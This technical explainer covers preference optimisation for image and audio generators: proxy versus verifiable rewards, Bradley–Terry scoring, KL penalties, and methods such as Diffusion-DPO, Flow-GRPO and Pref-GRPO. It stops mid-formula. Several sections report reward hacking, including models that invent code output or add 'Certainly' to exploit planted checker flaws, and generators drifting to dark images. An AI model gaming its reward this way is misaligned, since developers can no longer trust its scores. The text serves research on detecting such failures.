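# Preference optimisation for image and audio generators without verifiable rewards

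## Generators, rewards and human preferences

Preference optimisation is a late stage of training that adjusts a generative model towards outputs that people prefer. By then, the model has already learned from a large collection of images or recordings how to produce new ones, usually from a written prompt, but many of its outputs are still dull, malformed or irrelevant. Language models go through a similar stage, but a program can check some of their answers, such as the result of a sum. There is no right answer for a picture of a harbour at dusk or a guitar loop, so developers of image and audio generators train on a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality people care about but doesn't always match it.

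The work is recent, above all for sound. In a March 2025 literature search for *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that apply group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) methods to images, video, speech and other media. These methods score several outputs for one prompt and reinforce the better ones.

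### From noise to a picture or a sound

Diffusion models are a standard design for both image and audio generators. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to a clean image in growing amounts until only noise remains. A neural network then learns to reverse this process. In the usual version, the network receives a noisy image and predicts the noise that was added to it. *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025) derives this version from first principles.

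To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which the broad structure settles before the detail. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, runs this process on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result into pixels.

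Flow matching, which *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) classes as a specific kind of diffusion model, simplifies the path between noise and data to a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

Here x is a clean training example, ε is noise of the same size, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all data). The velocity along this line is constant, x − ε, and the network learns to predict it from x_t and t alone. Suppose a pixel has the noise value −0.4 and the clean value 0.8. Its velocity is 1.2, and its value halfway along the line is 0.2. Many other pairs of noise and image pass through the same halfway point. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains that the best possible prediction is therefore the average of all the velocities compatible with that point. To generate a sample, the model starts from fresh noise and takes, say, 40 small steps,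 each of which adds one fortieth of the predicted velocity.

The network takes the prompt as an extra input. Samplers often strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then pushes the prediction further in the direction from the second result to the first. This makes outputs follow the prompt more closely without using a reward.

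Liu and colleagues note that generating a single image can take dozens to hundreds of steps, so sampling takes a lot of compute. Often only the finished image receives a reward, and that reward doesn't show which step was responsible for it.

### Sound as a sequence of tokens

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Autoregressive audio generators produce sound the same way, but they first need a set of tokens for sound, which a neural audio codec provides. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) describes a typical codec as having three parts: an encoder that compresses the waveform into a series of short frames, a quantiser that replaces each frame with entries from a fixed codebook, and a decoder that turns those entries back into sound.

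One codebook entry per frame is a crude approximation, so many codecs quantise in layers. The first layer picks the nearest entry, and each later layer codes the error left by the one before. Each layer adds a token per frame, so the token count climbs quickly. Many of the codecs listed in *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) run at 50 or 75 frames per second. *TokenSE* (2026) uses four layers in a system for cleaning up speech. With four layers at 75 frames per second, ten seconds of audio come to 3,000 tokens.

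Once sound is a string of tokens, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) can learn to predict the next token, and the codec's decoder turns the finished string into audio. Two speech systems, AudioLM (2022) and VALL-E (2023), established the approach. AudioLM produced coherent continuations of spoken recordings. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) recounts that VALL-E adapted to new speakers without further training by treating text-to-speech as language modelling over codec tokens. *TokenSynth* (2025) lists MusicGen among the systems that brought the method to music, and *Shao* (2026) still generates music as a stack of token layers, which the decoder turns into a waveform.

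An autoregressive generator assigns a probability to every token, and the product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole clip. Diffusion and flow-matching models need much more computation to produce the probability of an output. Most preference methods raise the probability of good outputs and lower that of bad ones, so adapting them from language models to diffusion or flow matching requires a substitute for this probability.

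### The recipe from language models

A generator trained only on examples learns to imitate them, which is not quite what its users want. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* that the usual training objectives, likelihood and reconstruction error, often don't reflect how good an image looks, whether its content is correct or whether it is physically plausible. Developers of language models faced the same problem earlier, and researchers working on images and sound borrow heavily from their solution.

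Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how language models are trained in three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers then teaches it the format. The final stage optimises the model against a reward, and it has two branches.

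The older branch is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs for the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to raise the reward model's score. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence standard in 2022. Lambert reports that it used roughly 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation. Even with so little data, Liang and colleagues report, a model with 1.3 billion parameters followed instructions better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

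The newer branch replaces the reward model with a check of the answer. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final number from its response and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. This kind of training spread through the industry after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and current recipes combine both branches over many rounds. Image and audio generators mostly have to rely on the first branch, or on a substitute for its reward model.

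### Turning choices into scores

Human choices come as preference pairs, each consisting of a winning and a losing output for the same prompt. The winner only has to be better than the loser, so it may not be good. Ordinary use of a product can supply these pairs. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for every prompt, and Lambert reports that companies with this kind of interface fine-tune on users' picks.

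A reward model has to turn such pairs into a score for a single output, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output i has a hidden score r_i, and that the chance of i winning against j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two outputs have equal scores, people prefer each one 50% of the time. A gap of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable.

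To train the reward model, developers usually start from a network that already processes the medium and add a small output layer that produces a single score, r. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). This is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, and the correction is stronger in the second case.

The formula is a convenient approximation of human taste. It ranks every output on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert warns that measured preferences may be circular, and that they shift as a person labels more examples. Some projects also discard the strength of a preference. They record it on a scale of five or eight points, then keep only which output the person preferred.

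### Reward minus drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step would be to train the generator for the highest possible score. In practice the objective has a second term:

maximise (average reward) − β · KL(trained generator ‖ base model)

The base model is the generator before preference optimisation. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained generator has drifted from it. For each output of the trained generator, we divide its probability under that generator by its probability under the base model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the trained generator favours outputs that the base model would almost never produce. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this drift.

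The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those it learned from. If training moves the generator far enough from those outputs, high scores no longer indicate quality. Lambert describes a typical pattern in which the score keeps rising while quality, as measured by people or independent tests, peaks and then falls. Raising the score without improving the output is known as reward hacking. The penalty also protects abilities that the reward does not measure, such as basic coherence.

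The objective has an exact theoretical solution, in which the generator multiplies the base model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β favours higher scores more strongly. If the base model produces two images equally often and their scores differ by 1, the better image becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. An output that the base model could never produce stays impossible at any β, so this optimisation only reweights what the generator can already do. The penalty slows reward hacking but cannot rule it out, because r is still the proxy score.

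Work on images also uses KL regularisation towards a frozen copy of the model. Liang and colleagues find it in all the main training pipelines for diffusion models, including GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A reward can also be used without any training. Best-of-N generates N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that a ranker scores highest, where a ranker is any model or person that orders several outputs. Suppose the ranker is perfect and a user wants an output from the top tenth of what the generator can produce. One attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the best of eight 57%, and the best of sixteen 81%. Every request takes N times the computation, which is a lot when one image takes dozens of steps. Best-of-N is also a useful baseline, because if a trained generator cannot beat it with the same ranker,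 the training has mainly saved computation at generation time. With a bad ranker, a larger N makes it more likely that at least one poor output is scored too highly and chosen.

### Asking people directly

A rise in the proxy reward shows only that the optimiser worked. People have to judge whether the images or sounds got better, and researchers ask them in several ways.

Audio researchers have long relied on the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The scores are easy to read but hard to compare, because one panel's 4 may be another's 3. People also tend to rate an item relative to what they heard before it. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people are more reliable at choosing the better of two outputs than at rating one on an absolute scale. In MUSHRA, a stricter listening test, listeners compare several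 systems side by side, along with a hidden reference recording and "anchors", deliberately degraded versions that mark the low end of the scale. Researchers can also convert separate ratings into preference pairs, preferring an output rated 5 to one rated 3, but these pairs tend to carry a weaker signal than direct comparisons.

Side-by-side tests yield a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Some studies count a tie as half a win and others drop ties, which can shift the result noticeably when the two systems are close. A win rate is relative to an opponent, so a generator can beat its own base model 70% of the time and still be poor. A 60% win rate from 100 independent votes has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which barely excludes 50%. With 1,000 votes, the margin falls to about three points.

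Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise pairwise comparisons among many systems on one scale. Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, made this kind of comparison familiar for AI systems. If two systems are d Elo points apart, the higher-rated one has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and a Bradley–Terry score gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

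| Elo gap | Bradley–Terry gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 70 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

A system rated 70 points below another still wins about two in five comparisons against it, although a gap of that size can look decisive on a leaderboard. As with reward scores, only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for systems rated in the same pool of votes.

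## What it means for a reward to be verifiable

A reward is verifiable when a check can settle whether an output did the task. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, which introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

v(x, y) = α if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise

The developers set α to 10 and kept the KL penalty. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were maths problems with known answers. The other half came with a testable constraint, such as a word limit, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

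For a reward to be verifiable, its check has to give the correct result for any output the model produces, and it has to test the task itself. A program that counts words provides a verifiable reward when the task is to write a poem of fewer than 50 words, but only a proxy reward when the task is to write a good poem, because even an accurate word count can't establish that the poem is good.

Real checks meet this standard to different degrees, even for text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how such checks fail. Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they recognise only 86–93% of right ones. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. In one experiment, an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

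| Task | Check | What the verdict leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a sum | Compare the final number with the known answer | Whether the working was sound |
| Write a program | Run it against tests | Inputs that no test covers |
| Paint a given word on a sign | Read the picture with character recognition | Misreadings, and everything else about the picture |
| Show four giraffes | Count them with an object detector | Miscounts, and whether they look like good giraffes |
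| Write a moving story | Have a judge model apply a rubric | Whether a story that meets the criteria is moving |
| Make a sound that fits a caption | Compute the CLAP score | Whether a higher score means a better fit |

### Gold answers, recordings, metrics and verdicts

A gold answer is a reference output that people accept as correct. To use one, a checker also needs a rule for deciding when another output matches it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on rewrites that were mathematically identical to the gold answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Some verifiable rewards need no gold answer, such as one that checks a word limit.

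A recording or photograph that matches a prompt is a weaker reference than a gold answer because it shows only one way to satisfy the prompt. Given a real recording for the prompt "Birds chirping and thunder strikes", a clip with different birds and an earlier thunderclap may satisfy the prompt equally well, but a reward for closeness to the recording would score it lower.

Automatic metrics are easy to run and repeatable, so people can easily mistake them for checks. A given clip and caption always get the same CLAP score, but no score marks the point at which the clip fits the caption. Work on rubrics also uses "verifiable" in a looser sense. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists verifiability among the properties of a good rubric, meaning that evaluators can apply each criterion independently and reproducibly. This is useful, but a judge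 model can apply a criterion reproducibly and still give the same wrong verdict each time.

If a listener prefers clip A to clip B, no program can show that she is mistaken, so on questions of taste her choice has an authority that no metric has. But her choice rests only on her own reaction, and the next listener may prefer B. Broukhim and colleagues report that annotators agreed on only 60% of choices between music clips in one large project, compared with 75% for text summaries. Random choices would give 50% agreement. If every pair of clips divided listeners in the same proportion, 60% agreement would mean a split of about 72 to 28. A reward model trained on such choices learns to predict the majority's preference, even though a sizeable minority disagrees.

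### The TangoFlux argument

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TangoFlux*, set out why all this matters for sound. TangoFlux is a flow-matching model that turns written descriptions into audio clips, and the paper first appeared in December 2024. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Preference optimisation needs preference pairs.
2. Developers of language models can build these pairs from checked answers, ready-made reward models or existing human feedback.
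3. Text-to-audio has no gold recording for a prompt and no ready-made reward model. Human labelling is too laborious at scale, and audio-language models (language models that accept sound as input) give feedback that is too noisy.
4. The pairs therefore have to come from a proxy, for which the TangoFlux team chose the CLAP score.

Unlike DPO, GRPO can learn from scores instead of pairs, but it has the same problem because those scores also need a source.

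Audio recordings are not scarce, but there is no test of whether two clips are equivalent. TangoFlux trained on 45,000 captioned clips from a single dataset, AudioCaps. A maths checker can reduce 1/2 and 0.5 to the same number, but nobody has a program that recognises two acceptable thunderstorm clips as equivalent. Recordings are still useful in bulk. Hung and colleagues evaluated their model partly with the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of a whole set of generated clips with those of a set of real ones. It does not score individual clips, as building a preference pair requires.

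Programs can check some properties of generated audio, so "no verifiable rewards" is slightly too strong for audio as a whole. A program can measure a clip's length exactly, estimate the tempo and key of a piece of music, or transcribe generated speech and compare it with the script, although a correct transcript doesn't show that the speech sounds natural. These checks cover only part of the task, as do the image checks below. A prompt for a sound effect gives a program less to check.

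The claim about reward models was nearly true in 2024. MusicRL had already trained one earlier that year on people's choices between music clips, but Broukhim and colleagues list its dataset as private. So people could build a reward model for sound, but other developers had none to download. This part of the argument no longer holds, as the 2026 work described below shows.

Human labelling has proved feasible but expensive. For *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), music experts ranked groups of four candidates, produced from about 500 prompts with four sets of captions and lyrics each. The developers kept the pair with the largest gap in preference from each group. The experts therefore had to listen to about 8,000 clips to produce about 2,000 pairs, whereas TangoFlux got 20,000 pairs per training round from its automatic ranker.

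The argument shows that sound generators need some proxy, but not that the proxy should be text–audio similarity. A reward model trained on human choices is also a proxy, and so is a rubric. The contrast with language models holds only for tasks with checkable answers.

### Text without an answer key

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real language-model use is open-ended, such as stories, advice and brainstorming. A short story, like a soundscape, has no gold answer to check it against. Developers now train models on such tasks using rubrics, which a judge model applies to each response.

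With a fixed rubric, a model can keep raising its score after its writing has stopped improving much. In experiments on fiction, Motwani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on absolute rubric scores. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the base model, as judged by the stronger model GPT-5.2, levelled off early at around 55–65%.

Their own method changes the target as training proceeds. A frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward is its share of wins against the others in its group. Every 100 steps, the method adds a new criterion with half the total weight and spreads the rest over the older criteria. This version reached a win rate of about 75% by step 1,300. In 70.5% of comparisons, human readers preferred its stories to the base model's, which is more convincing because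 people made the judgement.

A model can improve by judging itself because picking the better of two stories is easier than writing the better one. Motwani and colleagues tested this with best-of-N, letting the base model choose among its own attempts, and its picks beat single attempts more than half the time from N = 2 onwards. This can work for audio only if a judge model can detect differences that the generator fails to produce reliably. The TangoFlux team thought that audio-language models could not do this well enough in 2024. Audio was therefore at a disadvantage partly because it lacked good judges, which is easier to fix than a lack of right answers.

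### Counting giraffes and reading signs

Rewards for images come closest to being verifiable when the prompt asks for something that can be counted or read. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes" or "a photo of a bench left of a bear". An object detector finds the objects in the generated picture, and a program compares their number, colour and position with the request.

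Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned this benchmark into a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching image generator. For counting, the reward is

r = 1 − |N_generated − N_requested| / N_requested

When the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with three or five earns 0.75. When the prompt specifies colour or position, the picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

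Their other task was to paint a given text on a sign. A character-recognition program reads the picture, and the reward is

r = max(1 − N_errors / N_characters, 0)

where N_errors is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the text in the picture into the requested text. If the prompt asks for HARBOUR and the sign reads HARBOR, one edit out of seven characters leaves a reward of 0.86.

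Training raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, above the 84% of GPT-4o, and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Position improved most, from 24% to 99%. Liu and colleagues also trained versions without the KL penalty, and measured image quality on a separate set of varied prompts:

| Measure | Base model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object training:** GenEval accuracy | 63% | 95% | 95% |
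| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| **Text training:** text accuracy | 59% | 92% | 93% |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

DeQA and ImageReward are learned models, so they are proxies too, but the drop from 4.07 to 2.77 is hard to dismiss. Two generators passed the object check equally often, yet one made much worse pictures. In this experiment, the penalty for drifting from the base model preserved the quality that the reward didn't measure, but training took longer. *Tulu 3* found a related pattern in text, where models that drifted further from their starting point typically scored lower on average across benchmarks.

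Another reason for caution about the 95% is that the same pipeline supplied the reward and the final score, so a quirk of the detector could inflate both. Still, the generator's performance on unfamiliar prompts suggests it learned something general. On object types absent from training, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, it produced five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with quite different prompts, its score for two-dimensional spatial relations nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for texture fell slightly.

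Liu and colleagues call both rewards verifiable. That is fair if the task is to make a picture in which the detector finds four giraffes. It is approximately fair if the picture must really contain four giraffes, because the detector is a learned model and may miscount overlapping animals. If the goal is a good picture of four giraffes, the detector's count is a proxy.

### Errors that average out and errors that pay

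An imperfect checker can still be a useful teacher, depending on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose it accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, and that its mistakes are otherwise random. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2), wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.8. The difference, J, is 0.7. Only this difference matters in GRPO, because GRPO compares each output's reward with its group's average. The learning signal is weaker than with a perfect checker but still favours right answers. At J = 0 the signal disappears, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

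Results from language models are broadly consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of its groups of attempts. The average score stayed within one percentage point of the run with correct results, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. Replacing the tests with a small judge model did much more harm, lowering the best score from 0.90 to 0.70, though only in a single run.

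*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) examines systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger because they depend on its output. The researchers planted flaws in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model began writing Python-like code and inventing its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no planted flaws. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of sound arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The researchers also found that accuracy can collapse even when the checker makes very few such errors at the start, so measuring its error rate before training is not enough.

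This limits how much reassurance image and audio developers can take from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. In that study, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical, legal and financial questions using rubric scores, which they call semi-verifiable rewards. Models trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the frontier models used as reference judges. Very weak judges did harm, and one left a small model well below its untrained baseline. But the study did not test whether models could exploit a judge's biases, which is the main worry with a learned image or audio reward.

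An object detector's mistakes depend on the pixels, so the same picture produces the same mistake every time, and a generator can learn to reproduce whatever caused it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect this. Their correction relies on audits, meaning extra feedback about whether sampled outputs are really correct. The simplest audit for pictures is to have people look at them. This would also catch the loss of quality in the unpenalised Flow-GRPO runs, which need not involve any detector error, since an ugly picture that really contains four giraffes correctly passes a check for four giraffes.

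### Preference learning for sound, before and after 2025

The TangoFlux team was working in an area with little published research. Of the 30 papers that Broukhim and colleagues selected from about 500, half analysed emotion, mainly in speech. Only nine dealt with generating audio, all from 2021 or later, and only one of these, BATON, covered text-to-audio. It trained on yes-or-no labels from listeners.

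The true number was somewhat higher. The reviewers left "speech" out of their search terms and considered preprints from their main search only if they were among the most-cited fifth, which disadvantages recent work. They included only one text-to-audio entry, missing both TangoFlux and its predecessor Tango 2, which also trained on preference pairs. The search was too narrow to give an exact count, but the field would still be small with the few missing papers included.

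Music has changed most since then. By October 2026, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) presented preference alignment as a stage of training for music models of any design. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator whose developers collected human preferences on musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, and trained a separate reward model for each. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) names TuneJury as another reward model built on human annotations. It also trains generators directly on rubric scores from off-the-shelf audio-language models, the kind of judge that the TangoFlux team had rejected as too noisy. All of these signals are still proxies. WanSong's musicality reward, for example, reflects what its annotators tended to prefer.

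Other kinds of audio have moved more slowly. *GSRM* (February 2026) reported that reinforcement learning for speech was almost entirely limited to single utterances and offline generation, and that no earlier work had used it to make live, two-way conversation sound more natural. *VoxAudio* (August 2026) notes that most preference work on audio still optimises a single reward for meaning. For soundtracks generated from video, *HarmoniDPO* (2026) still ranks clips with model scores because expert comparisons of synchronisation and sound quality cost too much to collect at scale.

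## Turning a ranking or a score into a training step

A listener's choice or a CLAP score can improve a generator only if a training procedure uses it to change the network's weights. The right procedure depends on how much information the signal carries. A preference pair shows only which of two outputs is better, while a scalar score gives each output a number. Some scores also have a usable gradient, which shows how the score would change if each pixel or audio value changed slightly. A reward model can supply a gradient because it is a neural network, provided the developers have its weights. Human raters and programs that count objects in an image can't supply one.

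Developers can always simplify a signal, for instance by ranking scored images and keeping only the best and worst as a pair. Turning human choices into scores is harder, because they first have to train a reward model.

### Diffusion-DPO: an error in place of a probability

DPO, which researchers introduced for language models in 2023, turns pairs into a training loss. It starts from the exact solution of the reward-minus-drift objective, described earlier. Rearranging that solution to find the score gives

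r = β · log(p_trained / p_base) + a constant for the prompt

Any trained generator therefore implies a score for every output. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · [log(p_trained / p_base) for the winner − log(p_trained / p_base) for the loser])

The loss falls when the winner gains more probability than the loser, relative to the base model. An autoregressive audio generator can compute these probabilities exactly from its tokens.

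A diffusion model has no such shortcut. If its sampler adds random noise at each step, many sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is a sum over all of them. A deterministic sampler follows a single path, but computing the probability then requires tracking how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that path at every step. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffusionNFT* that in practice researchers have to choose between an approximation that takes a lot of computation and a bound on the probability.

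Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation from 2023, uses the bound. It replaces each probability with the denoising error, which measures how badly the network predicts the noise that a program has added to a picture. A network that predicts this noise accurately for a given picture generally assigns high probability to pictures like it, so a low error stands in for a high probability. If E is the trained generator's squared error and E_base is the frozen base model's, the loss is

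−log σ(−β · [(E − E_base) for the winner − (E − E_base) for the loser])

For each pair, the program picks a random noise level, adds noise to both outputs and runs each through both models. This takes four network passes and generates no new images. For TangoFlux, Hung and colleagues use the flow-matching version, which has the same formula except that E is the squared error in the predicted velocity.

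Here is an example with β = 20:

| Model | Winner's error | Loser's error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Trained model A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Trained model B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Model A's error fell by 0.02 on the winner and rose by 0.03 on the loser. The gap is 0.05, which β scales up to 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Model B is worse than the base model on both outputs, with an error that rose by 0.03 on the winner and 0.13 on the loser. Its gap is 0.10, which β scales up to 2, so its loss is 0.13. By this measure model B is better than model A, although it models the preferred output less well than it did before training.

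When training TangoFlux, Hung and colleagues saw the flow-matching error grow for both the winner and the loser. Similarly, DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a language model while still improving the model, but they consider the effect less clear for flow matching. To counter the growth in error, they added the winner's ordinary flow-matching error to the loss.

### Flow-GRPO: adding chance to a deterministic sampler

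GRPO, which learns from scores, needs a group of outputs that differ by chance and a probability for each random decision. A language model provides both because it samples each token from known probabilities. The usual flow-matching sampler, however, is deterministic once it has its starting noise.

Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO, the method behind the gains in counting and sign painting described earlier, by adding fresh noise at each sampling step. In the notation used above, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all data), a step of length Δ becomes

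x_next = x_t + v·Δ − [s² / (2(1 − t))]·ε̂·Δ + s·√Δ·z

The first two terms are the ordinary step along the predicted velocity v. The last term adds new random noise z, and s sets its strength. Alone, this added noise would make the image noisier than the images the network was trained on at that stage, so the third term removes some of the old noise, which the network estimates as ε̂ = x_t − t·v. With this correction, the images at every stage follow the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. With 40 steps, the two samplers produce images that look equally good.

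Each step is now a draw from a bell curve centred on the first three terms, so its probability is easy to compute. Training on one prompt then goes as follows:

1. The generator produces a group of images, 24 in these experiments, and the program stores every intermediate step.
2. A reward model or checker scores the finished images. Each image's advantage is A = (its reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation.
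3. For every stored step, the program computes ρ, the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it.
4. Training raises ρ for images with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. It ignores any gain from moving ρ beyond a narrow band around 1, so that one group can't change the generator too much. A KL penalty limits drift from the base model.

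The penalty is also easy to compute. Both models' steps are bell curves of the same width, so the KL divergence depends only on the distance between their centres.

The noise has to be strong enough to produce different images. Liu and colleagues found that the reward rose slowly when the noise was low. When it was very high, the images were so poor that they received no reward, and training failed. The number of steps used to generate each image matters less. Cutting it from 40 to 10 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, although the ten-step images had blurred details and shifted colours. This works because GRPO only compares images within a group, and poor images can still differ in quality. After training, the generator uses 40 steps again.

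A weakness of the method is that it gives every denoising step the same advantage, whether the step set the composition or refined a small detail. Liu and colleagues describe several remedies in their survey of GRPO methods. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image from each intermediate one and credits each step with the resulting change in reward. TreeGRPO branches several images off a shared intermediate one, so differences in their rewards must come from the steps after the branch. "TreeGRPO" reports training 2.4 times as fast.

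*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) extends the approach to a flow-matching text-to-speech system, but adds noise only within a window of early steps and trains only on those steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion to a random sampler altogether.

### When small gaps cause large updates

Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, but it also discards the size of the differences:

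| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | 0.5015 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Both groups produce equally large updates to the generator. If the reward model's scores are only accurate to within about 0.01, the order in the second group is mostly noise. As with imperfect checkers, a consistent bias is more dangerous than random noise. If the reward model scores slightly darker pictures 0.001 higher, every group of near-identical pictures strongly trains the generator to make them darker.

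In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on the reward model HPSv2, its images drifted towards oversaturated colours. When they used the reward model UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards unnatural darkness. They instead compare all the images in a group two at a time and use each image's win rate as its reward. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

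If pairwise comparisons put four images in a strict order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising these gives exactly the same advantages as in the table. Four nearly identical images therefore still produce a full-strength update. However, comparisons can improve the order itself, because a model may be better at choosing between two similar pictures than at giving each a precise score.

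Win rates also let inconsistent judgements cancel out. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3, so the update treats them equally and only pushes the model away from D. But pairwise comparison would not remove a consistent preference for dark pictures either.

On UniGenBench, a benchmark on which another AI model checks how well images follow their prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3. Training on UnifiedReward scores raised this to 63.6, and Pref-GRPO raised it to 69.5, with large gains in text and logical reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that Pref-GRPO avoided the dark and oversaturated styles. However, the Pref-GRPO run used a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of pairwise comparison from that of a better reward model. Pairwise comparison also takes more compute,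 since a group of eight images needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and a group of 24 needs 276.

### DiffusionNFT: towards good samples and away from bad ones

Flow-GRPO trains on the sampler's steps, so it must store them and use a sampler that adds noise. DiffusionNFT, by Zheng and colleagues, needs only the finished images. It adds new noise to them, as in ordinary training, and changes what the network learns from each one.

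The method first turns each image's reward into a weight between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((reward − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)
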